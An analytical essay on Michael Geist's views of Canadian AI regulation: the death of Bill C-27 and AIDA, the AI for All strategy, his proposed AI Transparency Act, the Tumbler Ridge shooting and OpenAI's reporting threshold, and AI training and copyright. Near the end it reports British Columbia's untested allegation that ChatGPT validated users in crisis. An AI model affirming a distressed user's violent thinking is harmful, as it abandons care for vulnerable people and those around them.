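# Michael Geist on the Death of Bill C-27 and the Future of Canadian AI Regulation

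## What was Bill C-27, and why did Geist not want its AI law revived?

Bill C-27 was a Canadian federal bill, introduced in June 2022, that combined new privacy rules for businesses with the country's first proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill died on January 6, 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament.

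Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was one of the most persistent critics of Bill C-27's AI part. He holds a research chair in internet and e-commerce law. His *About* page lists his main outlets as a blog, the podcast Law Bytes, and columns in the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star. He also testifies before parliamentary committees, and first did so in March 1999 on the bill that became PIPEDA, the private-sector privacy law that Bill C-27 was meant to replace.

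Prorogation formally ends a session of Parliament, and any government bill that has not become law dies. The law firm Fasken explained in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) that the House of Commons can bring a bill back at the stage it had reached, by unanimous consent or by passing a motion. Otherwise, a government must reintroduce it from the beginning. Fasken thought Bill C-27 was unlikely to return unchanged because of the controversy over AIDA. The next government could therefore choose whether to revive the AI law, which Geist had been arguing against for almost two years.

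### Three laws in one bill

The *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, describes the bill's contents. The first part would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, which date from 2000, and given the Privacy Commissioner the power to issue orders. The second would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties. AIDA was new, but the first two parts came, with changes, from a November 2020 bill that died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021.

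AIDA covered only the private sector. It exempted government institutions and any product or service controlled by the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

Under the AI law, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would first have had to assess whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to identify the risks of harm or biased output, reduce them, and check that its measures worked. It would also have had to keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the software caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. The minister could have demanded the records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, and ordered the company to stop using or offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company convicted of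 breaking these rules would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater.

The bill left Cabinet to set the criteria for a high-impact system later, by regulation, so a company could have read the whole bill without learning whether it applied to its software. Cabinet would also have designed the scheme of administrative penalties and chosen the date on which the Act took effect. For enforcement, the minister could name a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but that official would have only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

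The Parliament of Canada's record of Bill C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), shows that it moved slowly. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced it on June 16, 2022. It passed second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, on April 24, 2023. The House industry committee held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 26, 2024.

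The committee began its clause-by-clause review, in which members vote on each provision and amendment, in April 2024. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025), members got stuck on the privacy tribunal, which opposition parties feared would delay enforcement and weaken the Privacy Commissioner. Members also discussed separating AI from privacy so that the privacy part could move ahead, but they never agreed to. Meanwhile, Geist wrote in his note to *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 203* that the review of the AI part was "still weeks or even months away".

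### Geist's case for starting over

Geist made his main argument against AIDA on April 19, 2023, five days before the bill's second-reading vote. *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill* (Geist, 2023) replied to an open letter that came out of Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, and was signed by some of Canada's leading AI experts. The signatories wanted the parties to move AIDA forward before the summer. They accepted that it needed amendments but called it "directionally sound", and they considered its reliance on later regulations a strength because such a framework could adapt as the technology changed.

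Geist wrote that AIDA was thin on principles and short on detail, and that it left nearly all the work to a regulation-making process that would take years. He saw this as the bill's central defect. The government had already had to publish a companion document explaining what it intended the bill to do. Geist welcomed the document but did not accept it as a substitute for a properly drafted law. He also objected that there had never been a full public consultation on the bill.

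His other complaint was practical, since the House had at most 43 sitting days left before the summer and Bill C-27 was "really three bills in one". Committee witnesses typically get five minutes for an opening statement, so an expert on both privacy and AI would have to pick which to talk about. Geist preferred that the government scrap AIDA, treat privacy reform as the urgent task, and open a public discussion of what an AI law should prioritise, what principles it should rest on and who should oversee it. If the government insisted on going ahead with everything, he wanted separate committees to study privacy and AI.

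Both sides were right about timing. The signatories had warned that missing the summer would mean significant delay, and it did. Geist had said that passage by then was unrealistic, and the committee did not start until the autumn. On the substance, Geist had the stronger argument. A flexible framework can make sense for a fast-moving technology, but regulations are not necessarily quick to write. Another critic, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast*, said the process "is not particularly agile". Parliament would also have been voting on a law without knowing whom it covered.

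In October 2023 Geist made his case to the industry committee. Champagne had promised many amendments but would not release the text until clause-by-clause review. Geist said this "broke the hearings" because witnesses had to comment on an old bill (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). He called AIDA a "skeleton" and could not see why the minister cared so much about being first. He pointed out that Canada had lived with its 1990s privacy choices for over two decades, and said members should expect whatever they passed now to be the rules in 2035 or even 2040. He also wanted independent enforcement, and he found it puzzling that the government's proposed definition of high-impact systems included search and social media algorithms.

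The amendments arrived only partway through the hearings and ran to 38 pages. More than 25 organisations and experts then asked the committee to separate AIDA from Bill C-27 and redraft it after a full public consultation, as the digital rights group OpenMedia reported in *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023).

Criticism of AIDA also came from outside civil society. Barry Sookman, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, told the committee that it would hinder innovation and fail to protect the public. He called the power it gave the minister an affront to parliamentary sovereignty, in testimony covered by Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023). As a fix, he pointed to a British private member's bill that would make AI regulations follow principles written into the statute and require Parliament to approve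 them. Borrowing those two features would have met much of Geist's objection to the drafting while keeping the flexibility that the Mila signatories valued, but it would not have addressed the lack of consultation.

### The post of January 22, 2025

Two days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Geist reviewed the Liberal government's digital policy in *Why Years of Canadian Digital Policy Is Either Dead (Prorogation) or Likely to Die*. He sorted the government's work into bills that prorogation had already killed and laws that American pressure would probably end.

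Four bills were in the first group, and Geist had a different explanation for each.

| Bill | Subject | How far it got | What went wrong, according to Geist |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-27 | Privacy and AI | House committee | Political disinterest |
| C-63 | Online harms | Never reached committee | Miscalculation, after years of delay in introducing it |
| C-26 | Cybersecurity | Passed the House, nearly through the Senate | A drafting error that would have nullified much of the bill |
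| S-210 | Age verification online | One House vote short of passing | Delays in House business |

Geist was glad to see the age verification bill die, but he saw privacy reform as the real loss. He traced that reform from the government's Digital Charter of May 2019 through the failed bill of 2020 to Bill C-27. Years of work and dozens of hearings never led to a final vote in the House. He gave AIDA only one sentence, calling it a "poorly developed" effort that was finished, "perhaps for good", now that the United States was moving to lighter rules on AI.

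That last remark is a forecast about politics. It is not a reason for leaving AIDA dead. For the reasons one has to go back to 2023, to the missing content, the missing consultation and the lack of an independent enforcer, none of which prorogation had fixed. (He would later add an argument against following the European model.)

"Disinterest" also only partly explains what happened to Bill C-27. It fits the ten months the bill took to pass second reading and the five more before the committee first met on it, but it fits the committee's 34 meetings much less well. The fight that held up the review was about the privacy tribunal, which Geist had told members he could accept if the courts treated it as an expert body. And in 2023 he had complained that the minister was rushing the AI part. The government was slow on privacy and hasty on AI, and because it put both in one bill, each held up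 the other.

The second group consisted of measures already in force that were meant to make large technology companies pay. Geist thought the digital services tax was the most obvious target. On his first day, Trump had ordered an investigation of foreign taxes that disproportionately affect American companies, and Geist expected Washington to demand the tax's removal. He saw the same danger for the payments Canada required from streaming services and from platforms that link to news. Trump had also ordered a review of the North American trade agreement, which could bring both into negotiations even if nobody counted them as taxes. Geist (2025) made the same argument in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 224*, saying that prorogation and the inauguration, two weeks apart, had ended five years of Canadian digital policy.

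### Other explanations of the bill's death

Blair Attard-Frost, then a doctoral candidate studying AI governance at the University of Toronto, published *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* five days before Geist's post. Attard-Frost (2025) agreed with him about consultation and gave more detail. She wrote that government records showed officials had developed AIDA mostly in private with a selected group of industry representatives. Workers, marginalised communities and civil society groups were largely excluded. The committee later received 113 briefs, including one in which the Assembly of First Nations said a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations on the drafting. Attard-Frost's own brief asked Parliament to take AIDA off the agenda until the public had been adequately consulted, which is close to what Geist had proposed in April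 2023.

Geist and Attard-Frost disagree on what should come next. Geist wanted the government to hold the consultation it had skipped and then legislate properly, starting with privacy. Attard-Frost told Canadians not to wait for Ottawa. She pointed to the terms that American screenwriters' and actors' unions won on AI after their 2023 strikes, and to guidelines from Canadian professional bodies such as the Canadian Bar Association. Such rules can be adopted quickly, and the people who work under them help to write them. But they apply only within a workplace or profession, so they offer little to someone whose loan application a bank's software has rejected. Attard-Frost also expected a Conservative government, but the Liberals under Mark Carney won the 2025 election.

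In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, McGill University geographers Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) blamed missed opportunities for delaying AIDA until it died, and noted how closely the bill was tied to economic development. Fasken's lawyers agreed that AIDA had lacked consultation and left too much to regulations, but they were more hopeful than Geist about what would follow. They wrote of a "next attempt" at federal AI legislation that could avoid both faults.

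### Which predictions came true

Geist had largely predicted what happened to the digital services tax. On June 29, 2025, the government announced that it would rescind the tax to help its trade negotiations with the United States, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). Champagne, who had sponsored Bill C-27 and since become finance minister, made the announcement. Trump had moved to cut off trade talks over the 3% tax, Bloomberg Tax reported in *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The repeal took effect on March 26, 2026, according to Justice Canada's entry for the *Digital Services Tax Act* (2024).

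The government took longer to retreat on streaming. In May 2026 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, said large streaming services would have to put 15% of their Canadian revenues into Canadian content, triple the earlier rate. Within weeks the government told the CRTC to change course and promised the sector $600 million of public money instead. The American ambassador and the streamers' trade association had both objected, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (2026).

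The news law doesn't fit the forecast well. Its worst trouble came in 2023, when Meta blocked news links in Canada, well before Trump's return. Google's deal to pay $100 million a year remained in place after the inauguration, and an auditor reported on the first year of spending in October 2026. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, nonetheless judged that the government had "largely abandoned" the whole strategy, with taxpayers now covering what the platforms were supposed to pay.

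Geist was too pessimistic about the bills that died when Parliament was prorogued. He had written that little would remain of the digital agenda, but privacy reform returned in June 2026 as Bill C-36. The government has not reintroduced AIDA.

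## What choice did Geist say the new AI minister faced, and what did the government choose?

After the 2025 election, Mark Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. In *Solomon's Choice*, a May 2025 Globe and Mail column, Geist wrote that the post looked like "an impossible job dressed up in ambition". The Trudeau government had promised billions for AI while proposing a law that Geist considered out of step with the rest of the world, and he thought this combination had helped nobody. Geist said Solomon would have to decide whether to keep prioritizing funding and whether to follow Europe or the United States on regulation, and establish who in cabinet actually controlled AI policy.

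### The column of May 2025

Geist argued that Ottawa's spending on AI would never be "more than a rounding error" because worldwide investment already ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. He also doubted that the government spends this kind of money well, citing its billions for electric vehicle manufacturing and its support for businesses adopting e-commerce. He accepted that public money could help a domestic industry get started, but he would consider Solomon's tenure a failure if funding announcements became its hallmark.

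On regulation, Geist wrote that Canada was "going to have to pick a side" between Europe and the United States, and that Solomon could not avoid the choice. The Trudeau government had used the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their level of risk, as its "north star". The EU had hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt its policies. Geist instead saw an "anti-Brussels effect", with governments that wanted an AI industry steering away from Europe's early rules. The United States under Trump offered flexible guidelines and put growth first. In Geist's view, Canada risked losing companies and capital to the United States if it followed Europe, but could face real harms from AI with no effective legal response if it followed the United States.

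This was a new complaint about AIDA, and it is in tension with Geist's earlier complaint that the bill left too much to regulations. The EU AI Act lists its high-risk uses in the law itself, so someone could agree with everything he said about AIDA's drafting and conclude that Canada should have copied Europe more closely.

Solomon had the title of AI minister, but the industry department had always run AI policy, and Canadian Heritage had a large say in copyright. Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board were also involved. Geist expected AI to become a "shared responsibility", which in his experience means long delays while officials seek consensus and protect their departments' authority.

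### Solomon's first answers

In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure the economy benefited from AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). His regulatory work would focus on privacy and data protection. He argued that international constraints on AI had not worked because neither the United States nor China wanted any, and that Canada would be wasting its time by acting alone. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reported that he also promised "billions of dollars in investment".

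In the same speech, Solomon said Bill C-27 was "not gone" but needed re-examining. Two weeks later he was more definite. Hemmadi (2025), in *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, reported that the government would not bring AIDA back wholesale but was considering which parts to revive. Solomon promised an updated "regulatory framework" that would include copyright, and said Canada could not have "no regulation and have the Wild West". Hemmadi also noted that the Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against governments that put new requirements on American technology firms. This threat gave Solomon a reason to be cautious, whatever he thought of the EU AI Act.

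Canadian businesses disagreed on this. Mike Murchison, who runs the Canadian AI company Ada, wanted the government to reintroduce Bill C-27 with additions to promote access to AI.

By October 2025 Solomon was promising privacy legislation and rules that were "light, tight, right". BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws as experts warn Canada is behind* covered a Montreal conference where other speakers rejected the idea of a trade-off between rules and growth. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, argued that rules make innovation possible. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said regulation was not a "zero-sum game". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted Canada to align its rules with its allies' and work towards international treaties.

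### The 30-day consultation

Solomon had said in June that he would not go into a "little black box", consult 5,000 people and come out with a purely Canadian solution. In October his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy. More than 11,300 people gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarised the answers and reports with the help of four companies' language models, and human reviewers checked the models' output. The department published the summary on February 2, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

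More than 160 civil society organisations and experts had already protested against the "sprint" in an open letter. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) complained that the survey questions favoured economic benefits over harms. The critics then set up their own consultation.

In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Geist criticized ISED's summary of the expert reports, in which, he wrote, "everything matters and few trade-offs are acknowledged". He compared it with summaries he had made by uploading all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, and found that the experts were blunt and often disagreed. They wrote that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, and that slow government was part of the problem. Some thought grants shielded companies from the market and that the government should buy their products instead. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others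 warned that broad rules would handicap domestic firms.

Geist's method had a weakness, because he asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement as well as themes, and a chatbot asked for disagreements will probably produce some. But ISED's text mostly supports his criticism. It mentions "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" and the need to speed up funding, but never says that delay has already harmed Canada. It endorses government procurement several times, so Geist went too far if he meant that it ignored the subject. It also recommends grants but omits the argument against them. On trust, it reports "widespread support" among the experts for safeguards and streamlined regulation, but doesn't mention those who feared that rules would slow companies down.

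The summary also softened the case for regulation. Taylor Owen of McGill University was one of the experts assigned to safety and public trust. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, he called for "binding legal mechanisms" in place of voluntary frameworks, and for a regulator that could audit algorithms and impose penalties. ISED's section on that theme refers to "transparent dashboards, trust labels and independent auditing platforms".

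In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor and colleague of Geist's, noticed something similar in the summary of the public responses. Calls for "meaningful regulation" and strict penalties were scattered through the summary, but its conclusion emphasised certification standards, audits and literacy programmes. She called this "a rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. The conclusion does keep one tougher idea, strict liability laws, which it lists under security. Scassa also credited ISED for publishing the raw data and the expert reports, which made Geist's comparison possible.

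Geist told a parliamentary committee in March that the report on the public response was unfaithful too. The evidence for that is weaker. ISED said openly that stakeholders were "divided" between optimism and scepticism, but it gave no numbers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. The method is crude, since anyone who wrote "privacy" could be counted as worried about ethical harm, but the result fits ISED's description of a split.

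### AI for All

Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026, about five months after the latest date Solomon had suggested in October. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced targets of raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and creating 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust its "north star" and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. The strategy relies on new privacy and online safety laws and a stronger Canadian AI Safety Institute to build that trust.

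The accountants' body CPA Ontario pointed out that the strategy does not mention a standalone AI law. The strategy proposes watermarks for AI-generated content and a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" to help people identify trustworthy products. On June 15 the Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked Solomon whether he would introduce an AI bill like the one in Bill C-27. Solomon did not say yes or no, and instead told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology about the strategy's principles, its job targets and its "almost 50 action items".

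In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, written on launch day, Geist liked the commitment to open-source AI, which he thought would lower costs for smaller companies and reduce dependence on a few proprietary systems. He also liked the plans to make health data more available. On copyright, he approved of the decision to help creators use AI through a $50 million programme without imposing new licensing mandates.

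Geist called the decision to drop an EU-style act "justifiable", since the European framework had "failed to take hold worldwide" and the EU had struggled to implement it. He was much more critical of the strategy on transparency. It offered future work, a reference to watermarking and a voluntary certificate, but would not require companies to disclose which works they used to train their models. Geist also thought privacy and online safety laws would leave gaps, such as automated hiring decisions and police use of AI. He doubted the government's sincerity on privacy because, on the same day, the government was pressing for mandatory metadata retention in another bill. He called the result "AI Strategy 1.0", with the law still to come.

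The government tabled its online safety bill (C-34) six days later and its privacy bill (C-36) five days after that. Geist's complaint about deferral was then partly out of date, but the gap on transparency remained.

Geist is right that the strategy's spending is tiny next to global AI investment, but the programme is meant to change what happens in Canada, where the money is a larger share. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative MP, put the commitments at $2.3 billion when she questioned Solomon in committee. According to the strategy, Canadian AI developers have raised a little over $37 billion in venture capital altogether. The new commitments equal about 6% of that, which is enough to matter if the government aims the money at things private investors neglect. The better of Geist's two arguments against leading with spending is that the government could waste the money.

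Geist was largely right about cabinet. When committee members asked about copyright, Solomon said his colleague Marc Miller was "seized with that". He referred them to the defence industrial strategy for cybersecurity and to Treasury Board rules for the government's own use of AI. Solomon did win one important file, since he tabled the privacy bill himself, a job that had belonged to the industry minister in 2022.

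### Did Canada have to pick a side?

The government has so far not chosen between the American and European approaches. It declined to write an AI act, which suits Washington, but then introduced privacy and online safety bills with a regulator to enforce them, which is closer to Europe's approach. Owen had recommended much the same, writing that effective AI governance does not necessarily require a general AI law, at least at first, and that Canada could start with online harms and privacy legislation and add a standalone law if those fell short.

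Geist's proposal also falls between the EU and US models. By March 2026 he was calling for an AI Transparency Act, a binding law that would require disclosure without adopting the EU's whole system of risk levels. He conceded that risk-based analysis "may have a role to play in future regulations". If such a law is a sensible option, Canada never had to choose one model or the other.

The alternatives were harder to see in May 2025. Geist's column treated the Trump administration's policy as the American approach, but states have since passed binding laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*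 (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws support Geist's claim that the European model has not spread, at least to the United States. They cover a handful of very large companies and deal mostly with disclosure, whereas the EU AI Act sorts AI systems of all kinds by risk. But they weaken his warning about losing companies to the United States, because a similar Canadian law would require little of the big developers beyond what California or New York will already require. It would also be much like part of the law Geist wants.

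Europe, meanwhile, has kept its own AI law. Since August 2026, AI systems there have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to Global News' *Europe's new AI transparency rules are in effect* (2026). Europe now has binding rules on the subject where Geist found Canada's strategy weakest, though this does not show that other countries are copying the EU.

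Solomon also still opposes acting alone. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, he said the world needed a global AI safety board very soon, an idea Carney has also been promoting. An international body could spare Canada from choosing between the American and European models, but only if other governments agree to set one up.

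### Haste and delay

In March 2026 Geist warned MPs that the pressure to "do something quickly" on AI was understandable but risky. Ten weeks later he criticised the government for putting off the hard choices. These positions appear to conflict, and his best answer to that is in his March testimony.

In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), Geist argued against reviving Bill C-27 under a new name, adding AI chatbots to an online harms law written for social media, and reforming copyright while the courts were still deciding cases. He thought these steps were premature. But he asked Parliament to pass a modern privacy law, because everyone agreed that the current one was badly out of date, and a transparency law, because secrecy was damaging public trust. In other words, Parliament should move quickly where the problem is familiar and people broadly agree on it, and wait where they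 don't. That is a reasonable rule, and it matches his position in 2023.

The rule works better for privacy than for transparency. Parliament had been considering privacy bills since 2020, but the government had not yet held a dedicated consultation on AI transparency when Geist asked for a transparency act, and lack of consultation had been one of his main objections to AIDA. Part of his proposal also bears on the copyright dispute he wanted to leave to the courts, because it would require companies to disclose the works they train on, partly so that creators could seek to have their works removed.

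The government then consulted on AI transparency, with a September deadline, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian government consults on increasing AI transparency* (2026). Geist published his submission as *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026). He had criticised the delay in June, but it allowed the kind of consultation he had wanted for AIDA.

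## What would Geist put in its place?

Instead of AIDA, Geist wants a disclosure law, a stronger privacy law and a copyright exception for AI training. The disclosure law is the newest of these ideas. Geist (2026), in *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, told a Senate committee on April 21 that an AI Transparency Act should make companies:

1. publish their user-safety policies, including the standards for going further than flagging content or banning a user;
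2. disclose which works are in their large language models, so that creators can ask to have theirs removed;
3. report every year on the demands that governments and police make about users or content.

The Act would not ban any AI system or sort systems by risk. Geist thinks a law like this can address real concerns without locking in rules that new technology may soon make outdated.

The duty on training data is the oldest of the three. In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) asked the House heritage committee for transparency about datasets in October 2025. The other two duties came out of his response to a mass shooting four months later. By March 23, 2026, he had combined all three into one proposal for the House industry committee, and they became the three "pillars" of his September submission to the federal government.

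### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

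OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described what happened in a letter to Solomon. An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

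O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had since changed its test. It had brought in mental health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago", and it had made its criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a Globe and Mail column written within weeks of the shooting, Geist argues that the real lesson of the case was that Solomon had to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to find out how any of this worked.

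If Geist's Act had been in force since early 2025, a journalist or an MP could have read OpenAI's threshold and asked whether it was too strict. OpenAI would presumably have had to publish the looser criteria too, and someone could then have asked whether it would review the accounts it had banned under the old ones. In fact, it promised to review previously flagged accounts only after the shooting. This is the most likely way disclosure could have helped, but only if an outsider had noticed the change, the company had agreed to a review, and the police had acted on what it found.

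The Act would not have changed the June 2025 decision itself, because a company meets Geist's first duty if it publishes a threshold and then applies it, even if the threshold is high.

The British Columbia government describes the events differently. Its lawsuit, filed in San Francisco in September, alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the RCMP, the national police, and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the claim. If it is true, publishing the policy would not have exposed the problem, because the disagreement was about how to apply it to one account. Geist wrote that OpenAI "should be judged based on its processes and whether it properly adhered to them", but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the file on that account.

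OpenAI has so far withheld its policies and Van Rootselaar's conversations with its products from British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The commissioner asked for both in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce them. The Canadian Press reported on October 30 that OpenAI was challenging the order in court. The dispute supports Geist's case, since even a regulator has spent months trying to get a company's policies. But the commissioner also wants the conversations, which Geist's Act rightly would not make public.

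The third duty also has a drafting problem. In the column, Geist wanted companies to publish the number of "disclosures to government or law enforcement". His April statement and September submission refer to "demands" instead. If OpenAI had phoned the RCMP on its own initiative, it would not have been answering a demand, so the later wording could leave out the kind of referral people were arguing about. Requiring companies to count both would fix this.

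### Should AI companies have to call the police?

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. In September the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026).

Geist opposes a duty to report. He distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot says, which governments were already debating, and making a company watch what its users say. He thinks the second would encourage more corporate surveillance of private conversations, and that a low threshold could expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies carry people's text messages, emails and stored documents, so the same reasoning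 would apply to almost everything anyone writes.

Some invented numbers show why the threshold matters. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and reviewers report every one of them but also wrongly report one user in ten thousand, the police will get about a hundred false reports for each real one.

Giansante (2026) argued for enforceable reporting duties in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, a post giving her own view on the website of the technology law clinic CIPPIC. She pointed out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no penalty for getting them wrong, which she thinks will always favour inaction.

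The comparison with banks is useful, but it doesn't directly support a duty to call the police, because Canadian banks send their reports to FINTRAC, a federal intelligence agency that analyses them before passing anything on. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, proposed something similar for chatbots in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*. He wants Parliament to set the threshold and an independent body to assess flagged conversations, with staff who can tell a violent fantasy from a plan.

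Bélisle-Pipon shares Geist's fear of surveillance. He argued that people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, and that the most vulnerable may stop if they think the police are reading. But he sees that danger in OpenAI's voluntary promises, which allow private conversations to reach the police under rules the company writes for itself.

The best reply to Geist is that leaving the matter out of legislation does not keep the threshold for reporting users high. Canada had no law requiring reports, yet OpenAI loosened its criteria and then promised ministers it would strengthen them further. A statute could protect users by specifying when a company may *not* report them, as well as when it must.

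Geist is more open to this than his headline suggests. He wrote that if the published standards turned out to be too strict, government should help develop uniform requirements for all intermediaries. He and Bélisle-Pipon therefore disagree mostly about order, since Geist would see the policies first and regulate later if necessary. That made sense in February, when ministers were still learning how OpenAI made these decisions, but there is less reason to wait now that the company has admitted its old threshold would have missed a case it would report today.

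Neither disclosure nor police reporting deals with what ChatGPT said back to Van Rootselaar, which OpenAI has never revealed. The province's lawsuit alleges that the product had a history of validating users in crisis. Bélisle-Pipon wants rules on how companies design and test a model's responses to someone who talks increasingly about violence. Geist's privacy objection does not apply to such rules, since a company can test a model without reading anyone's conversations, but his Act does not include them. (Bill C-34 would cover some of this ground.)

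### Training data and copyright

Many countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Geist told MPs in March that Canada should consider adding one to stay competitive, and told senators in April that the lack of one may already be driving AI development abroad. He opposes mandatory licences for training. Creators who object could use the disclosures required by his second duty to find their works and opt out.

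His cultural argument is that developers can leave Canadian material out if it costs more or is harder to use than other material, which would mean "less Canada in the training data and less Canada in the outputs". He compares this with the news law, after which Canadians saw fewer Canadian news sources on social media and more substitutes.

Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at Osgoode Hall Law School, supported much of this in the second hour of the March hearing. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that training turns "the meaning into math", and that Canada's fair dealing rules probably permit most of it already. She sees uncertainty about the law as the obstacle. She warned that compulsory licences would favour the richest companies, because universities and start-ups could not pay for them. But she criticised licensing schemes that rely on owners'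 rights to opt in or out, so Geist's position is a little friendlier to creators than hers.

Many creators want to be asked and paid before anyone trains on their work, and Geist's plan still gives them much less than that. A novelist could learn that her book is in a model and ask the company to remove it, but she would get no money. Since it is hard to take one book out of a finished model, her request would mostly affect the next one.

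The news law is also weaker evidence than Geist suggests. Meta did block news, but Google agreed to pay and kept its links. Some AI developers might pay for Canadian work too, especially if they want to sell to Canadian governments and businesses. Opt-outs let each creator choose, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they also remove Canadian works from the training data, so the models could end up with the same gap that exclusion would leave.

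The second duty may also be the hardest to carry out. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), the discussion paper for the federal consultation, noted that developers rarely publish detailed information about their datasets and that there is no widely adopted standard for documenting where the data came from. The EU AI Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Geist asks for disclosure of which works a model includes, which sounds like more than Europe requires. That is awkward given his warning that Canada will lose out if it becomes an outlier. A searchable register or a summary in the European format might be a workable compromise, but a summary would not tell the novelist whether her book was in the model.

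### Privacy and foreign orders

On privacy, Geist would accept more flexible rules on using personal information to train AI in return for closer scrutiny of its outputs. He told senators that Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU were relaxing their rules on training, and that Canada would face pressure to follow. He wants outputs scrutinized more closely because AI can combine harmless pieces of information to identify people or work out things they never disclosed.

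Geist proposes "inference auditing". He did not define the term in his April statement, but such an audit would presumably test whether a system can re-identify people or draw sensitive conclusions about them from ordinary data. For example, a system might infer that a woman is pregnant from her shopping, her sleep and the times she travels, even though she has told no one.

He is right that a privacy law focused on collection can miss this. But the bargain gives up a protection that regulators already know how to enforce in exchange for one that is still mostly an idea. Colin Bennett, a political scientist who has studied privacy for over 40 years, reminded MPs at the March hearing that the Privacy Commissioner was already investigating ChatGPT for training on Canadians' data without consent. Bennett also raised the problem that chatbots invent false information about people and give them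 no way to correct it, which an audit of inferences might not catch.

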